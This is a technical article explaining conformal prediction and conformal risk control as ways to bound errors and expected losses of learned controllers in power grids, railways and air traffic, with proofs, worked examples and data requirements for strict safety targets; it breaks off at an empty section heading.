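# Conformal risk control for AI decisions in transport and power grids

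## What do conformal guarantees promise about a learned controller?

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that puts a margin of error around a model's predictions. The user compares a trained model's predictions with the known outcomes of past cases, then replaces each new prediction with a range or set of possible outcomes. The past errors determine how large the set must be to contain the true outcome with at least a chosen probability, say 90%. The model can be a neural network whose workings nobody can explain, and its errors can follow any distribution. A newer extension, conformal risk control, limits the expected loss instead of how often the set misses the true outcome.

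Conformal prediction comes from Royal Holloway, University of London. In *Machine Learning* (2025), an annotated reissue of his 1996 inaugural lecture, Gammerman recalls the discussions at Royal Holloway that led to it. Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik's *Learning by Transduction* (1998) showed how to attach a degree of confidence to each prediction of a support vector machine, a type of classifier. The simpler "split" version, which engineers now use most, dates from a 2002 paper by Papadopoulos and colleagues, according to Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates's textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024).

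Such a margin is attractive to anyone responsible for a learned controller, a system trained on data that chooses or recommends actions in a physical network. But the guarantee only limits how often a prediction about the network misses, averaged over many cases. Whether the resulting action is safe depends on how much of the decision rests on that one prediction.

### The decisions at stake

On a railway, a driver or an automatic system has to read the signals and brake in time, while a control centre decides which train takes which track. After an accident or technical failure, control-room staff may have only minutes to change a train's speed, path or platform, and the effects of a local change can spread through the whole timetable (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025, *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures*). Air traffic controllers keep aircraft a prescribed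 distance apart, and their supervisors split and merge sectors of airspace so that no controller has too many aircraft at once. A self-driving car steers among pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers, often with a second or less to react and no control room to consult.

Grid operators manage power flows. Dispatch is the schedule that sets how much power each generator produces. Physics then determines how the current spreads over the lines, and some line may end up carrying more than it can bear. An overloaded line heats up and expands until protective equipment disconnects it. To prevent this, an operator can shift production from one plant to another (redispatch), switch lines or connections to reroute the current, limit consumption, or use batteries. Every remedy takes time to work, so Mussi and colleagues give each decision a "last time to decide", which is the deadline minus the time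 the action takes.

Under the N-1 criterion, a grid must stay within its limits both now and after the loss of any single credible component, such as a line, a transformer or a generator. Suppose two identical parallel lines, each able to carry 100 megawatts, are the only link between a wind farm and a city. If they are carrying a total of 120 megawatts when one fails, all 120 shift to the other line and overload it. The operator may therefore send no more than 100 megawatts over the pair, even though the two lines together could carry 200. On a real grid, checking the criterion means simulating the failure of each component in turn, and repeating those simulations for every switching action under consideration.

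These simulations take time, which is one reason for the interest in learned models that estimate flows quickly. *Trustworthiness Layer for Foundation Models in Power Systems* (2026) combines such a model with conformal prediction and examines whether training on one or two simultaneous outages carries over to as many as five.

### Learned systems mostly advise

The European research project AI4REALNET gives a fair picture of how far learned systems have come in these control rooms, because companies that run the networks take part: the grid operators RTE and TenneT, the German and Swiss railways, and NAV Portugal for air traffic. It runs from October 2023 to March 2027 on a budget of about €4 million. Researchers develop and test its systems in three open-source simulators, Grid2Op for power grids, Flatland for railways and BlueSky for air traffic. The project has six use cases, chosen to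 match industry needs.

CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, the project's official progress report up to September 2025, allows for a range from full human control, through people and AI learning from each other, to full control by AI. Most of the work is closer to full human control. In the grid use case, an assistant recommends remedies for overloaded lines and the operator decides. Ricardo Bessa, the project's coordinator, states in the slides *AINETUS* (2026) that humans remain accountable and that AI gives them decision support. LF Energy's *AINETUS*, the project page of the open-source toolkit that grew out of this work, describes tools that extend an operator's judgment rather than replace it, with uncertainty estimates as a core component. Leyli-Abadi, Bessa, Viebahn and colleagues (2025) add in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*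 that a regulatory authority should validate the decisions.

Mussi and colleagues report that railway operators are also exploring systems that detect a problem, choose a new schedule and carry it out on their own, while a supervisor reviews performance and adjusts settings such as delay thresholds.

Conformal methods are only a small part of the project's public results so far. The progress report lists conformal prediction among the techniques the researchers advanced for estimating a model's uncertainty, but it includes no experiments or coverage figures. Conformal methods do not appear in any of the titles of the 17 project publications listed on CORDIS.

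### From past errors to a margin

A recommendation to an operator usually depends on a forecast, for instance that a line will carry 460 megawatts after a proposed switch. The operator wants to know how far off that forecast could be. The model's errors on its training data are a poor guide, because a model tends to fit the cases it learned from better than new ones.

Split conformal prediction avoids this problem by dividing past cases with known outcomes into a training set and a calibration set. The calibration set is used only to set a threshold. As Angelopoulos and colleagues describe it, the procedure has five steps.

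1. Train the model on the training cases and then leave it alone.
2. Choose a nonconformity score s(x, y), a number that measures how badly an outcome y fits the model's prediction from the input x. If the model forecasts a quantity f(x), the usual choice is the absolute error |y − f(x)|.
3. Compute the score of each of the n calibration cases, and sort the scores from smallest to largest.
4. Choose the risk level α, here the largest acceptable rate of misses. Calculate (1 − α)(n + 1), round it up to a whole number k, and take the k-th smallest score as the threshold q.
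5. For a new input x, output the prediction set: every outcome y whose score s(x, y) is at most q. With the absolute error as score, this is the interval from f(x) − q to f(x) + q.

Coverage is the probability that the prediction set contains the true outcome. The claim is that these steps bring coverage to at least 1 − α.

The method also works when the output is a category rather than a number. Bellotti and Zhao (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI*, give the example of a patient who has one of four diseases, A to D. An ordinary classifier would output B, while a conformal predictor might output the set {B, D} at the 95% level. The doctor then knows which two diseases to test for. Similarly, a camera system that reads railway signals could output "caution or stop" when rain blurs the image, and the train could brake for the stricter of the two.

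Coverage holds for any score, but a badly chosen score makes the sets too large to be useful. Using the absolute error as the score gives every forecast the same margin, in calm or gusty wind. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe two common fixes. One divides the error by an estimate of how noisy the outcome is for that input, so the margin grows when conditions are hard to predict. The other, conformalized quantile regression, starts from a model that estimates a lower and an upper limit, then moves both limits outwards or inwards by the same amount. The resulting interval need not be symmetric around the forecast, which suits quantities that jump more in one direction than the other.

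### Why coverage follows from ranks

The proof assumes only that the cases are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order does not change their joint distribution. Cases drawn independently from one fixed distribution are exchangeable. So are cards dealt from a well-shuffled deck, although they are not independent, since an ace on the first card makes an ace on the second less likely. Measurements from consecutive hours on a grid are generally not exchangeable, because neighbouring hours resemble each other and shuffling would destroy that pattern.

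We assume that the n calibration cases and one new case are exchangeable. The calibration cases were not used in training, so the score is a fixed rule that treats every case alike, and the n + 1 scores are exchangeable too. We also assume for now that no two scores are equal. If we rank the scores from smallest to largest, the new score has probability 1/(n + 1) of taking each rank, so the probability that it is among the k smallest is k/(n + 1).

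The prediction set contains the true outcome exactly when the new score is at most q, the k-th smallest calibration score. This happens exactly when at most k − 1 calibration scores lie below the new score, which means that its rank among all n + 1 scores, counting from the smallest, is at most k. Coverage is therefore k/(n + 1). Because k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up, coverage is at least 1 − α, and ties between scores can only raise it.

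The n + 1 in step 4 also follows from the proof, which counts the new case along with the calibration cases. With 100 calibration cases and α = 0.1, the total is 101, so the 90th smallest score would guarantee only 90/101, or 89.1%, and the formula gives the 91st instead. For very small calibration sets, k can exceed n. With eight cases and α = 0.1, k is 9 but there are only eight scores, so the method returns every possible outcome, which is valid but not useful.

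### An example with 99 forecast errors

Suppose a model forecasts the flow on a line that can carry 500 megawatts. An engineer draws 99 hours at random from a year the model has not seen and records how far each forecast was from the measured flow. With α = 0.1, k is 0.9 × 100 = 90, so the margin is the 90th smallest error, say 24 megawatts, and nine errors are larger.

Another hour, drawn from the same year, has a forecast of 460 megawatts. Its interval, 436 to 484, stays below the limit, so on this evidence the operator can leave the line alone. If the forecast were 485, the interval would run from 461 to 509, and the operator would have reason to consider redispatch. The new error is equally likely to take any of 100 ranks, and in 90 of them the interval contains the true flow. Coverage is therefore exactly 90% if there are no ties, which agrees with the general formula that Marques F.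 (2023) proves in *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction*.

For an engineer who cares only about overloads in one direction, the signed error (measured flow minus forecast) is a better score than the absolute error. The absolute error counts a flow far below the forecast as a miss, even though it cannot overload the line in that direction. Adding the 90th smallest of the 99 signed errors to the forecast gives an upper limit on the flow, and the whole 10% allowance applies to flows above that limit. The limit is lower than or equal to the one from the absolute error.

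*Quantifying uncertainty in forecasts* (2026), from Norway's grid operator Statnett, compares conformal prediction with bootstrapping, quantile regression and Bayesian neural networks for forecasting flows of balancing power over Statnett's links to other grids. The methods produced intervals that responded to the data in very different ways.

### "Distribution-free" and "finite-sample"

Statisticians call the guarantee distribution-free because it holds whatever distribution the cases come from. The errors in the example could follow a bell curve, have two peaks or include extreme outliers. But the guarantee does assume that the cases are exchangeable, which is a strong assumption for a network that changes with the seasons, with new equipment and with the controller's own actions. It also holds for any model, so it is not evidence that the model is good. A forecaster that always predicted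 zero would also reach 90% coverage, but its interval would be too wide to act on. Bellotti and Zhao judge a conformal predictor by the size of its sets, because the method already fixes how often they contain the true value.

"Finite-sample" means that the guarantee holds for 99 cases as well as for 99,000, whereas many classical results hold only as the amount of data approaches infinity. This property is a strength of the method, and I would call it the main one if it were not so easy to misread.

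The 90% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over new cases. If the cases are independent and the scores have no ties, the long-run coverage from a single set of 99 cases varies around 90% with a standard deviation of about three percentage points. One engineer's margin may cover 87% of future hours, while a colleague's, calibrated on another 99 hours of the same year, may cover 93%. Stricter levels also need more calibration data to give a finite margin, with at least 99 cases at α = 0.01 and at least 999 at α = 0.001.

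The guarantee is also marginal, meaning it holds on average over all kinds of cases and not for each kind. If one hour in ten is stormy, a margin that covers every calm hour and no stormy hour has 90% coverage. Operators look hardest at the hours when the forecast is close to the limit, and the proof doesn't ensure 90% coverage among those. Bellotti and Zhao point out that the guarantee depends on correct code as much as on exchangeable data, and they recommend measuring coverage on fresh cases even though a theorem guarantees it.

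Finally, coverage counts every miss equally. A flow one megawatt above the interval counts the same as one 200 megawatts above it, although the first may go unnoticed and the second may trip the line. To distinguish them, an engineer has to quantify the harm from each miss and control the expected harm, as conformal risk control does.

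## How does conformal risk control bound the next loss?

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022) proved in *Conformal Risk Control* that a user can tune a system on past losses so that its expected loss on the next case is at most a chosen level α. A loss is a number that measures the harm done in one case. The user adjusts a single parameter λ, and larger values make the system more cautious. In the line-flow example, λ could be the number of megawatts the engineer adds to each forecast to get an upper limit on the flow.

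### The rule and its conditions

Lᵢ(λ) is the loss that the system would have on case i at setting λ. The engineer knows the outcome of each past case, so she can compute its loss at every setting. The first n loss functions are for the calibration cases, and the last one, Lₙ₊₁, is for the new case. The theorem has five conditions.

- The n + 1 loss functions are exchangeable.
- No loss ever exceeds a known number B.
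- Each loss is monotone, so it never rises as λ increases.
- Each loss is right-continuous, which means that where it drops suddenly, it already has the lower value at the point of the drop.
- At the most cautious setting, λmax, every loss is at most α.

The chosen setting λ̂ is the smallest λ for which

(L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

If no setting passes, λ̂ is λmax. The method guarantees that the expected value of Lₙ₊₁(λ̂) is at most α. The left side of the rule is the average loss over n + 1 cases, with the unseen case assigned the largest possible loss.

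Right-continuity is a technicality and holds automatically if λ comes from a finite list. The last condition is harder to meet because it requires a fallback that does almost no harm. A train can stop, but a power grid has to keep running, so its fallback, such as conventional dispatch, may also have losses. The engineer has to show that these losses never exceed α.

### An example with 99 hours

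Suppose the engineer defines the loss as the number of megawatts by which the flow exceeds the upper limit, divided by 20 and capped at 1. An excess of 5 megawatts gives a loss of 0.25, and an excess of 20 megawatts or more gives a loss of 1, so B = 1. With α = 0.1, the expected excess (capped at 20 megawatts) may be at most 2 megawatts.

She has 99 calibration hours. The losses from those hours plus B may total at most 0.1 × 100 = 10. Since B = 1, the losses may sum to at most 9. She tries margins in whole megawatts.

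| Margin λ (megawatts) | Sum of the 99 losses | Sum plus B, divided by 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.6 | 0.116 |
| 11 | 9.5 | 0.105 |
| 12 | 8.5 | 0.095 |

She chooses a margin of 12 megawatts. At 11 megawatts the average calibration loss is 9.5/99, or 0.096, which is below 0.1, but the new hour could add a loss of 1 and raise the average to 10.5/100, or 0.105. With similar errors, an upper limit with 90% coverage might need a margin of 19 megawatts. The loss-based margin is smaller because most misses are small and now add little to the average loss.

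With the cap, an excess of 200 megawatts counts the same as one of 20. Raising the cap to 200 megawatts while keeping the target at 2 would leave no room for calibration losses, because the 100 hours together may have a total excess of 200 megawatts and the new hour alone could use all of it. The margin would then have to be at least as large as the largest of the 99 errors.

Engineers do not always know the worst possible loss. *Multivariate conformal uncertainty propagation in multitask atomistic simulation* (2026) set the bound B to 0.95 times the largest calibration loss, and its average losses still followed α closely. The results changed little when it used 0.8 instead. The theorem does not cover this shortcut, because a new case can have a larger loss than any past one. I would not rely on it for a power grid where the worst loss is a blackout.

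### Why the bound holds

The proof compares λ̂ with a setting that the engineer could choose only if she knew the new case's loss function as well.

1. Let λ′ be the smallest setting at which the n + 1 real losses average at most α. It exists, because at λmax every loss is at most α.
2. λ̂ is at least as cautious as λ′. At λ̂ the calibration losses plus B total at most (n + 1)α. The new loss is at most B, so the n + 1 real losses also total at most (n + 1)α. This means λ̂ passes the test that defines λ′, and λ′ is the smallest setting that passes. If the engineer had to fall back on λmax, λ′ cannot be larger than that either.
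3. The loss never rises with caution, so Lₙ₊₁(λ̂) ≤ Lₙ₊₁(λ′).
4. Put the n + 1 loss functions in a bag and forget which one is new. λ′ depends only on the contents of the bag. By exchangeability, each function in it is equally likely to be the new one, so the expected value of Lₙ₊₁(λ′), given the bag, is the average of all n + 1 losses at λ′. That average is at most α. (Right-continuity ensures that the average meets the limit at λ′ itself and not only just above it.)
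5. Since this holds for every bag, it also holds on average over bags. Together with step 3, it gives an expected loss of at most α at λ̂.

Step 4 generalizes the ranking argument from conformal prediction, and conformal prediction is a special case of the theorem. In that case, the loss is 1 if the nonconformity score of the true outcome exceeds λ and 0 otherwise, so the expected loss is the probability of a miss and B is 1. Then λ̂ is the smallest λ that at most α(n + 1) − 1 calibration scores exceed. With 99 cases and α = 0.1, nine scores may exceed λ, so λ̂ is the 90th smallest score, as before.

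### How close the risk comes to alpha

A system that always chose λmax would also satisfy the theorem, so it matters how far the rule's risk falls below α. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the risk is at least α − 2B/(n + 1) under three extra conditions: the losses are independent draws from one distribution, they are never negative, and the probability that a loss jumps at any given setting is zero. In the example with 99 hours, the risk would lie between 0.08 and 0.1.

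One B/(n + 1) comes from assuming the unseen case has the largest possible loss. The other arises because the average loss can jump past the target when a single case's loss drops. The factor of 2 cannot be improved in general, but it is 1 for the 0-or-1 loss of conformal prediction. *Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control* (2026) extends the result to allow up to M losses to drop at the same setting. The gap then becomes (M + 1)B/(n + 1), where n counts only the cases in one group. This matters when λ moves in coarse steps and many losses drop together.

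Angelopoulos and colleagues calibrated a model that outlines polyps in images of the gut, with the missed fraction of each polyp as the loss. Over 1,000 random splits with 1,000 calibration images each, the average risk was 0.0987, just below the target of 0.1. The standard deviation was 0.0114, so the measured risk was above 0.1 in many individual splits. Some of that spread comes from measuring the risk on only 781 test images, and some is real variation between calibration sets.

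### When more caution does harm

Monotonicity is a strong assumption for a physical network. An operator who disconnects one line to relieve another may overload a third. If a larger, more cautious λ makes the operator switch lines more often, it will increase the loss in some hours.

Angelopoulos and colleagues show with an artificial example how badly the rule can fail. A small version has nine calibration cases, B = 1 and α = 0.2, so the calibration losses may sum to at most 1. There are 1,000 ordinary settings and a safe one where the loss is always 0. At each ordinary setting, a separate fair coin toss sets each case's loss to 0 or 1, so the true risk is 0.5. The chance of at most one loss in nine tosses is 10/512, or about 2%. Around 20 of the 1,000 settings will therefore pass by luck, and the rule selects the first of them. The new case's tosses are independent of the calibration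 tosses, so its expected loss is still about 0.5, although the user asked for at most 0.2. With more settings and coins biased towards a loss, the expected loss can get arbitrarily close to B.

Only step 3 of the proof breaks. λ̂ is still at least as cautious as λ′, but that no longer makes its loss smaller.

One remedy is to design the system so that its loss is monotone. *NL2RCtrl* (Bayat and Jungers, 2026) does this for software that builds a vehicle controller from a written request. A language model translates the request into formal logic several times, and the controller must satisfy all of the k most frequent interpretations. A larger k is more cautious, but there may be no controller that satisfies them all, in which case the system abstains and the loss is zero. If the system fails to build a controller at some k, it must also abstain at every larger k, which makes the loss monotone.

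The guarantee limits the probability that the system issues a controller and the controller violates the request. A user would probably care more about the share of issued controllers that violate the request, which can be much higher. If α is 0.05 and the system issues a controller for one request in five, up to a quarter of the issued controllers could violate the request.

Another remedy works for any bounded loss that meets the condition at λmax. The engineer replaces Lᵢ(λ) with the worst loss on case i at λ or any more cautious setting. This replacement never rises with λ, so the theorem applies to it, and the bound also holds for the real loss, which is never larger. The replacement can make the rule more cautious than necessary. In the coin example, nearly every replacement loss is 1 until λ is close to the safe setting, so the rule chooses that setting. If the losses are already almost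 monotone, the replacement adds little caution.

Taking the worst value for each case separately can overstate the average loss. Suppose one case has a loss of 1 at setting 3 only, and another has a loss of 1 at setting 4 only. After the replacement, both have a loss of 1 at every setting up to 3, although the real average never exceeds 0.5. A less conservative approach averages the losses first. The engineer starts at the safest setting and moves towards bolder ones while the average, with B included, stays at or below α. In 2022 Angelopoulos and colleagues proved only that approaches of this kind work as the amount of data approaches infinity.

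### Stability in place of monotonicity

Two papers from 2026 give bounds for finite data. Both depend on stability, meaning that changing one calibration case has little effect on the result.

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) studied the search from safe to bold settings in *Conformal Policy Control*, a paper mainly about how far a new policy may depart from a safe one. They found that the search alone guarantees a risk of at most α + Kε, rather than α. K is the fastest rate at which any loss can change with λ, and ε limits how far the chosen setting moves, on average, when one calibration case is swapped for another. A user who knows K can aim for a stricter level to restore the guarantee of α.

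One experiment tested the search on answers to medical questions, where software removes claims in which it has little confidence. The loss was the fraction of the remaining claims that were false. This loss is not monotone, because a stricter threshold can raise it by removing true claims and leaving a false one. Over 25 random splits, the search kept the loss at or below every target and retained at least as many true claims as the worst-value replacement did, often far more. These results are encouraging, but the theorem supports the method less than the experiment does, because the loss on a single answer jumps whenever the threshold passes a claim's score, and no small K describes such a loss.

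Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, splits the original proof into two steps. The first shows that monotone losses make the algorithm stable, and the second shows that a stable algorithm controls the risk. The second step does not need monotone losses. To define stability, he compares the algorithm with a reference algorithm that sees all n + 1 cases. He leaves out each case in turn, runs the algorithm on the other n, and records the loss on the case left out. The algorithm is β-stable if the average of these losses is, in expectation, at most β above the average loss of the reference algorithm. If the reference algorithm has a risk of at most α − β, the β-stable algorithm has a risk of at most α. For monotone losses β is zero, which gives the 2022 theorem.

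The size of β depends on what the user can assume.

For an arbitrary loss between 0 and 1, Angelopoulos requires independent cases, a finite list of settings and a safe setting with zero loss. The amount by which the risk can exceed α then shrinks slowly, roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of cases. Under his formula, with 101 settings, the risk can exceed α by about 0.075 with 1,000 cases, and getting the excess below 0.01 takes about 70,000.

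The excess over α is much smaller for smooth losses. Suppose the average loss falls through α with a nonzero slope as the setting becomes more cautious, and stays clearly above α at all bolder settings. If no single loss changes more than twice as fast as the average does at that crossing, the excess is at most 2/(n + 1), or 0.02 with 99 cases.

He also considers a system that answers only when its confidence exceeds a threshold, and controls the error rate among the answers it gives. The vehicle-controller guarantee did not cover this kind of quantity. The excess over α depends on how many places the threshold moves in the ranking of cases by confidence when one case is left out. If the largest such move is five places on average, then with 999 cases and α = 0.1 the excess is at most 0.009. A user can estimate this move by resampling the data.

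Prinster and colleagues compare their search with the corresponding rule of Angelopoulos. Their search is always at least as cautious and needs a form of stability that is generally easier to satisfy, but neither result is a special case of the other. Both methods require the user to know or estimate something about how the losses behave, while the theorem for monotone losses does not. Making the loss monotone, where a designer can, still seems safer.

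### A tighter bound on the unseen loss

For monotone losses, the rule is more conservative than necessary because it counts the unseen case as a loss of B at every setting, even at cautious settings where a loss of B is impossible. Bai and Ramdas (2026), in *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure*, start from a correction they credit to Yeh and colleagues (2025), which replaces B with U(λ), the largest loss that any case could have at setting λ. They then add their own step, called recertification, to use up any remaining risk allowance.

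One of their examples shows both steps. At setting λ, between 0 and 1, a high-loss case has a loss of 1 − λ and a low-loss case has half that. There are two calibration cases and α is 0.5, so the two calibration losses plus the bound on the next loss may total at most 1.5. If both calibration cases are low-loss, their losses sum to 1 − λ. The original rule bounds the next loss by B = 1, so it chooses λ = 0.5. The corrected rule replaces B with U(λ) = 1 − λ, the largest possible loss at setting λ, so it chooses λ = 0.25.

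To recertify, the engineer considers whether the new case is high-loss or low-loss. If it is high-loss, the full sample has one high-loss and two low-loss cases. She treats each of the three in turn as the new case and applies the corrected rule to the other two. The resulting losses of 0.75, 0.3 and 0.3 total 1.35, which leaves 0.15 of the allowance, or 0.05 per case. She may therefore lower λ until the loss on a high-loss case rises by 0.05, which happens at λ = 0.2. If the new case is low-loss, the same calculation shows that she may use any setting. Her choice must be safe in both situations, so she chooses 0.2. Repeating the procedure brings λ down towards 0.125.

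For any calibration set, the new setting is never more cautious than the original, and the guarantee still holds under exchangeability alone. Bai and Ramdas tested the method on an image classifier that gives a broader category when its prediction is uncertain. With 50 calibration images and a target of 15%, the original rule had an average risk of 14.21%. Repeated recertification raised the average risk to 14.95% and reduced the average prediction set from 10.77 to 8.92 labels. The calculation took about 138 milliseconds per image for 500 rounds, but 50 rounds achieved at least 95% of the gain in every setting they tried.

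The bound U(λ) can matter much more when α is small. In another version of the test, which gave every image the same mix of broad and specific answers, the original rule had a risk of 0.04% against a target of 2%, and U(λ) alone raised the risk to 1.96%. With thousands of calibration cases, U(λ) normally helps little because the gap of 2B/(n + 1) is already small.

### Guarantees for a single calibration set

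Like coverage, the expected loss is an average over calibration sets, but an engineer usually has only one. If she uses the 90th smallest of 99 independent errors as her margin, with no ties, the true miss rate is above 10% in about 46% of calibration sets, by a binomial calculation. A company that recalibrates every week with fresh data can expect the high and low miss rates to average out, while one that calibrates once and runs the system for years keeps the margin it got from a single calibration set.

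Such a company may prefer a high-probability guarantee. In *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021) choose λ so that the true risk at that setting is at most α, except with a small probability δ over the calibration data. Their method calculates an upper confidence bound for the risk at each setting, which falls below the true risk with probability at most δ. It then selects the smallest λ for which the bound is under α at that setting and every more cautious one.

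The proof is short if the risk falls continuously as λ increases. Let λ* be the smallest setting with a true risk of at most α. The risk at λ* is then exactly α, and any unsafe setting must be smaller than λ*. If the chosen setting is unsafe, the confidence bound at λ* must have been below the true risk of α, which happens with probability at most δ. Only the bound at λ* has to be right, so the engineer does not need to correct for checking many settings.

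The simplest confidence bound, from Hoeffding's inequality, adds √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) to the average calibration loss. With 99 cases and δ = 0.1, the added term is 0.108, so no setting could pass at α = 0.1, even one with zero loss on every calibration case.

The Clopper–Pearson bound is exact for a 0-or-1 loss. If K of n cases are misses, it is the largest miss rate at which the probability of K or fewer misses is at least δ. At δ = 0.1, five misses in 99 cases give a bound of about 9.2%, while six give a bound above 10%. The engineer can therefore accept at most five misses, where conformal risk control accepts nine, and her margin becomes the 94th smallest error instead of the 90th.

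Losses between 0 and 1 need another method. Bates and colleagues recommend one by Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, which tests whether the risk could be as high as R by tracking an imaginary gambler who bets on each case that its loss will be below R. If the true risk were R, the game would be fair, and the gambler would multiply the starting money by 1/δ with probability at most δ. If the money grows that much, the engineer rules out R as too high. The bound is tight when losses vary little from case to case. As a rule of thumb, Bates and colleagues suggest that about 1,000 calibration cases suffice at α = 0.1, and that rarer failures need more.

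These guarantees require independent cases, while conformal risk control requires only exchangeable ones. Treating related cases as independent makes the evidence look stronger than it is. *Risk-Controlled Selective LLM Answering by Pricing Label-Free Checks* (2026) had an average of 4.74 answers per problem, and errors on the same problem had a correlation of 0.45. For comparison with the ordinary bound, it also computed the Clopper–Pearson bound using one randomly selected answer per problem and averaged the result over 5,000 selections. Hours from the same storm should not be treated as independent either.

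### Testing settings in a fixed order

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) removes the need for a monotone loss by treating calibration as a series of hypothesis tests. For each setting on a finite list, the engineer tests the hypothesis that its risk exceeds α. She computes a p-value, which is small when the calibration losses are too low to fit that hypothesis. For a 0-or-1 loss, she can use the probability of seeing K or fewer misses in n cases if the miss rate were exactly α. If she rejects the hypothesis, she certifies the setting as safe.

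Every extra test adds a chance of certifying an unsafe setting by luck. The Bonferroni correction accounts for this by dividing δ by the number of settings. With 20 candidate margins and δ = 0.1, each test needs a p-value of at most 0.005, so with 99 cases only margins with two or fewer misses pass.

Fixed-sequence testing is less strict. Before looking at the calibration data, the engineer chooses an order for the settings, such as from the largest margin to the smallest. She then tests each setting at the full level δ and stops at the first failure. With 99 cases, she can continue as long as each margin has at most five misses. *Risk-Controlled KV-Cache Eviction* (2026) explains that this works because she can certify an unsafe setting only if the first unsafe one in the order passes, which has a probability of at most δ. If she tries several orders and picks the best result, she needs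 a further correction or fresh data.

Testing policies in a good order helps, but it cannot make up for weak evidence. In 300 trials at its main target, *Risk-Controlled Selective LLM Answering by Pricing Label-Free Checks* certified no policy with the Bonferroni correction. Two fixed orders certified a policy in 23 and 22 trials. No method certified a policy at a stricter target of 0.5%.

The same tests can control several risks at once. *When to Forget* (2026) studies when a software agent may edit its stored context. It limits two risks to 20% each and allows a 5% chance that either limit is exceeded. Each candidate policy has to pass an exact binomial test for each risk at the 2.5% level. If none passes, the agent keeps its context unchanged.

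Learn-Then-Test also works when the user must set two or more parameters, such as separate margins for summer and winter, whose combinations may have no single order from least to most cautious. *CARE* (2026), a safety layer for medical summaries, uses both approaches. Conformal risk control sets one threshold to limit invented statements, and fixed-sequence testing chooses a pair of parameters to limit omissions. The conformal guarantee requires only that the documents be exchangeable, while the fixed-sequence guarantee requires them to be independent.

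## What does a bound on average loss say about rare or severe failures?

A risk level of 10% may suit a warning about line flow. For a train that passes a red signal, a railway would want a level thousands or millions of times lower, and conformal risk control needs a great deal of data to achieve that. Suppose losses are never negative and a setting has zero loss on all n calibration cases. The rule still adds B for the unseen case, so the setting passes only if B/(n + 1) ≤ α, or n ≥ B/α − 1. With fewer cases, the rule always returns λmax, however good the system is.

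A high-probability guarantee needs more cases still. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, derived a binomial condition for it, which becomes simple when there are no failures in the data. If the true failure rate is α, the probability of seeing no failure in n independent cases is (1 − α)ⁿ. An engineer with a clean record can claim a rate of at most α once this probability is no larger than δ. She therefore needs ln(δ)/ln(1 − α) cases, rounded up. (This is the Clopper–Pearson bound with zero misses.)

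| Risk level α | Minimum for conformal risk control, B = 1 | Minimum for a high-probability bound, δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99 | 230 |
| 0.0001 | 9,999 | 23,025 |
| One in a billion | 999,999,999 | about 2.3 billion |

Both columns assume no failures. A single failure raises the required 230 cases to 388. The smaller numbers in the middle column also give a weaker guarantee. With 99 cases and α = 0.01, the margin is the largest of the 99 errors, and the true miss rate exceeds 1% in about 37% of calibration sets. In *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) consider 1,000 calibration cases sufficient for most purposes, but 1,000 cases are too few for any α below 1/1,001.

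Replacing B with U(λ), the largest loss possible at setting λ, doesn't help when the loss is 1 for an accident and 0 otherwise, because U(λ) is still 1 at every setting where an accident is possible.

### Failures per case and failures per hour

Safety standards in transport set targets per hour. The guidance to CS-25, the European certification rules for large aeroplanes, allows each catastrophic failure condition an average probability of about one in a billion per flight hour. The EU's common safety method for railways sets the same limit per operating hour for failures of a technical function that could lead directly to an accident with many deaths. For accidents that typically affect very few people, the limit is one in ten million.

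A conformal α is a rate per case, and the engineer decides what counts as a case. If a camera system reads signals ten times a second, it makes 36,000 readings an hour. An α of one in a billion per reading would then allow up to 36,000 times as many failures as a target of one in a billion per hour. Consecutive readings are also far from exchangeable, which the conformal guarantee assumes they are.

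It makes more sense to treat a whole journey as one case. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) does something similar for vehicles that react to each other, using the largest prediction error over an entire trajectory as the nonconformity score. For two-hour journeys, the hourly target becomes two in a billion per journey, which requires half a billion journeys, or a billion hours. The total is about a billion hours however the time is divided, because shorter cases need a stricter α. A fleet of 1,000 trains running 20 hours a day would need 137 years without a failure to collect that much data.

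The best reply is that a learned controller need not meet the target alone. Suppose it makes a dangerous error at most once in 10,000 hours, and a separate emergency brake fails once in 100,000 demands. If the two fail independently, both fail about once in a billion hours. The conformal part of the argument then needs only 9,999 hours without a dangerous error, or about 14 months of one train running around the clock. But wet leaves on the rails could break that independence by causing the controller to miscalculate its braking distance while also making the emergency brake less effective.

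### How far one calibration set can miss

The guarantees in the middle column are averages over calibration sets. For split conformal prediction, the spread around that average can be calculated exactly. If cases are independent and scores are continuous, each score's percentile in the true score distribution is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The coverage of a given calibration set is the percentile of its k-th smallest score, which follows a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution.

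For 99 cases and α = 0.1, coverage across calibration sets follows a Beta(90, 10) distribution. Angelopoulos and colleagues give its variance as α(1 − α)/(n + 2), which produces the standard deviation of three percentage points in the example with 99 forecast errors. About 6% of calibration sets have coverage below 85%. The standard deviation is roughly proportional to 1/√n and falls to 0.9 points with 999 cases. When (1 − α)(n + 1) is not a whole number, average coverage is slightly above the target. For 50 cases, the formula in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) gives an average of 90.2% and a standard deviation of 4.1 points.

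A spread of three percentage points either way may be tolerable at 90%. At stricter levels, the spread is larger relative to the target miss rate. With α = 0.001 and the minimum of 999 cases, the standard deviation of the miss rate is about 0.1%, as large as the target itself. One calibration set in twenty leads to a miss rate more than three times the target.

Binny and Dixit use the Beta distribution to find the coverage that one dataset achieves with probability at least 1 − δ. In the example with 99 hours, that coverage is 86% for δ = 0.1.

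### Averages over kinds of case

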